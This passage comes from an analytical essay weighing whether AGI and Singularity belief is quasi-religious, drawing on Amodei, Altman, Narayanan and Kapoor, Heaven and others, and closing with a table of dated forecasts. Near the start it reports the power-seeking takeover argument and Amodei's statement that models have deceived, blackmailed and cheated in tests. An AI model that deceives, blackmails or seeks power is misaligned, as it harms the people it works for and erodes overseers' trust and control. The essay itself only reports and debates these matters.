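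The pessimists Amodei has in mind reason that gaining power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on many tasks will learn to seek power and eventually take it from people. Amodei answers that they have mistaken a vague conceptual argument for proof. He says it assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers find that models pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from. He still considers the danger real, because models have deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests, and some future behaviour like this could be both persistent and destructive. The word "quasi-religious" adds nothing to this disagreement, which experiments can help to settle.

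Amodei's own prose has some of the tone he objects to. He calls the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and suggests that it may have been inevitable since people learned to control fire. Geraci treated that kind of certainty as a mark of apocalyptic writing. But Amodei also says that AI may not advance as fast as he imagines, and he gives a date that could be proved wrong. He writes that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously, which means between early 2027 and early 2028. He also called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and eight months later he published an essay arguing for a slower pace.

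Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks superintelligence will probably go badly by default, objected to the rule about doomerism. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he accuses Amodei of trying to look like the sensible middle by attacking anyone who speaks too plainly. Amodei gives few names, so a reader can't easily check whether the people he means lacked evidence or were only tactless.

Sam Altman still uses the word "singularity" but makes it sound much less dramatic. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, he writes that "We are past the event horizon" and then describes a world in which people still love their families and swim in lakes. He says the singularity "happens bit by bit" as wonders become routine, and he compares progress to an exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

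Altman is right about the curve, but this undermines his opening sentence. If something doubles every year, then from any point on the curve it will grow 1,024-fold over the next ten years, and ten years earlier it was about a thousandth of its current size. This would have been as true in 1950 as in 2025, because an exponential has no point at which it takes off. If progress is "one smooth curve", nobody can be past an event horizon on it. Altman would need some other sign that a boundary had been crossed, and he doesn't give one.

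Altman's essay makes forecasts that could turn out to be wrong. He expected systems that can "figure out novel insights" in 2026, and thought robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. The first forecast looks right, at least in mathematics, where Amodei was reporting progress on unsolved problems by January 2026. But a reader could accept both forecasts without calling the result a singularity.

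Commentators with very different views have read Altman's "gentle singularity" essay as an attempt to reassure. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* says the persuasion starts with the essay's title. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accuses Altman of telling people that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of Altman's statements sound more like pitches than attempts to think about the future.

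When Altman declared in July 2026 that the Singularity had arrived, Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted his gradual version with Kurzweil's, which is supposedly an unmistakable break. This overstates the difference, since Kurzweil had told Doctorow in 2005 that the change would be gradual and smooth. But the accompanying worry is sound, because if the Singularity can begin while ordinary life goes on, its supporters can count each new product as another sign of it.

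### A joke, a few churches and a survey

"Building God" is a running joke at AI industry parties, according to an essay in The Free Press. Its author has met nobody who means it literally. Researchers use the phrase to distinguish the AI they expect from technologies like social media. They mean later systems that improve themselves, become far smarter than people, and may be "functionally omniscient or omnipotent".

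This is one writer's impression of a social circle, but it helps answer critics who quote the phrase as a confession. It also means the researchers have a very strong claim to defend. The party talk is apparently closer to Ceglowski's idea of a godlike machine than the careful written sources are.

The essay rejects the theory that AI fills a "God-shaped hole" in people who have given up religion. It says AI workers are less religious than other Americans and find meaning in absorbing work, as people always have. Dnes.bg cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of San Francisco residents said they attended a place of worship less than once a year. Low attendance fits both explanations, since people who had given up religion would stay away whether or not they felt a hole.

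A few people mean the religious comparison literally. SRF reports that the Turing Church, which has a newsletter and a Discord server but no building, aims to create God through technology. The newspaper taz mentions a group called The Church of AI and reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" A chant at work is closer to a ritual than anything in Kurzweil's books, but it could also have been team spirit.

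The belief has spread well beyond the industry. The media scholar Michael Latzer surveyed internet users in Switzerland, and 45% said they believed in a future superintelligence, according to SRF. Among regular ChatGPT users, 25% expected the technology to make it possible to overtake biological evolution. Latzer worries that such ideas stop people from dealing with technology rationally.

SRF gives neither the wording of the questions nor the number of people who answered. The wording matters a great deal here because in German, as in English, "believing in" something can mean thinking that it will exist or putting one's trust in it. Someone who expects superintelligence and dreads it might answer yes, as might someone who thinks it is a few centuries off. The two percentages also describe different groups, so they don't show that fewer people hold the bolder belief. The survey is decent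 evidence that many Swiss people take superintelligence seriously. Showing that they do so religiously would require questions about what they hope for, what they do about it, and what would change their minds.

### Two ways of saying no without calling it a religion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the Singularity without speculating about why others believe in it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world without becoming a new kind of being. They use "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat AI. They don't mean that AI is unimportant.

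Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on separating three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and everyone else reorganizes their work around the products. The last stage is slow. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and routines, which took decades. Product development can only go so fast too, because the makers of a self-driving car need experience on real roads and can't accept more crashes to learn faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that power, meaning the ability to change the world, is what matters, and that people can limit a machine's power however clever it is.

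This is a serious reply to anyone who expects the whole economy to change within a few years, but it is weaker against Good's mechanism. An AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt AI before using it in its own research, and a program can test another program without endangering anyone. If self-improvement stalls inside the laboratories, it will probably be for the reasons Cunningham and colleagues examined, such as a shortage of computers. Narayanan and Kapoor do risk being proved wrong by naming abilities they expect machines not to develop, including persuading people to act against their own interests and forecasting events such as elections much better than trained people can.

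In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published by *MIT Technology Review*, Heaven (2025) compares AGI to a conspiracy theory rather than a religion. Heaven has reported on AI for more than a decade and watched AGI move from the fringe to the centre of the industry. He calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". He quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who says AGI differs from computers and the internet, which people also hailed as the future, because it doesn't exist.

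Vallor's point is a good reason to be careful with a word that companies use as if it named a product. It is a weak objection to the forecast, because it would apply equally to any invention that hasn't been made yet. "Conspiracy theory" is also an awkward label, since such theories usually allege that powerful people are hiding something, and the heads of AI companies announce their plans publicly. The likeness has to lie in how believers treat evidence. Some, for example, take every advance as confirmation and every delay as irrelevant, but Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI back and then forward again as results came in.

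The comparison with conspiracy thinking also involves religion. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) reports that Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion whom Heaven interviewed, finds magical thinking in the popular idea of AGI and links it to the "religious imaginaries" of conspiracy thinking. Two years earlier, Andreessen had applied the same label to the fear of AI, calling it "a conspiracy theory about math and code".

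### Whether the label shuts down the debate

Some critics dismissed concern about AI as cultish nonsense, and an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden argued in 2016 that these attacks were unusual because they denied that there was anything to debate. Eden thought they gave the public a largely false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered at all. If the concerns had any truth in them, governments would be left without a policy.

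His evidence that experts agreed was weak. He said nobody in the conference sessions he had organized argued for ignoring the risks, but people who thought the subject worthless would probably not have come. The cult label didn't keep the subject out of politics. By 2023 Andreessen was using it because officials in Washington had started to listen. Amodei says that officials then turned their attention back from AI's dangers to its opportunities. Critics were calling the idea a cult throughout those years, so the label can't by itself explain why attention to the dangers rose and then fell.

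Eden blames those who describe the concern as a religion, while Amodei blames those who made it sound like one. Neither offers much evidence about what changed the public's mind. Researchers could help by giving two groups the same warning about AI, telling only one group that critics call the warning's author a cultist, and comparing how well each group can explain what was wrong with the argument.

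Critics of the companies reply that the comparison is apt because the companies claim money and authority today in return for a future that nobody can inspect. Horgan gives a fair example, Altman's answer about the climate, which sets a definite loss now against an enormous gain later. The trouble with such promises is that a large enough one can justify spending on a very unlikely success. If a project costs a billion dollars and promises benefits worth a thousand trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of success is enough to justify it. If its backers promise ten times as much, one in ten million is enough. Nobody can measure chances that small, so no finding could show that the money was badly spent.

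This is the structure of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slight chance of heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice that belief requires. The religious comparison here identifies a specific fault in the reasoning, which prophecies of doom can share. Andreessen complains of opponents who want drastic measures because nobody can prove that a catastrophe won't happen, and Amodei rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake. The objection doesn't apply to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and can explain why. That is an ordinary argument about risk, and critics have to answer it by disputing the estimate.

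Most of these writers also made predictions of their own, though few attached a date.

| Forecast | Who made it | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Robots may do tasks in the real world | Altman, 2025 | 2027 |
| AI may autonomously build its next generation | Amodei, 2026 | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Money won't matter | Musk, quoted by Kahn | 2036 |
| AI will transform the economy only slowly | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Over decades |
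| AI, if allowed to spread, will bring more jobs and higher wages | Andreessen, 2023 | No date |
| AGI won't become a reality | Mensch, quoted by Fortune | No date |

The three forecasts with definite years all come from company heads whom critics accuse of preaching, although Altman and Amodei qualified theirs with "may". Andreessen demanded a testable hypothesis from his opponents but gave no year by which his own promise about jobs could be proved wrong.
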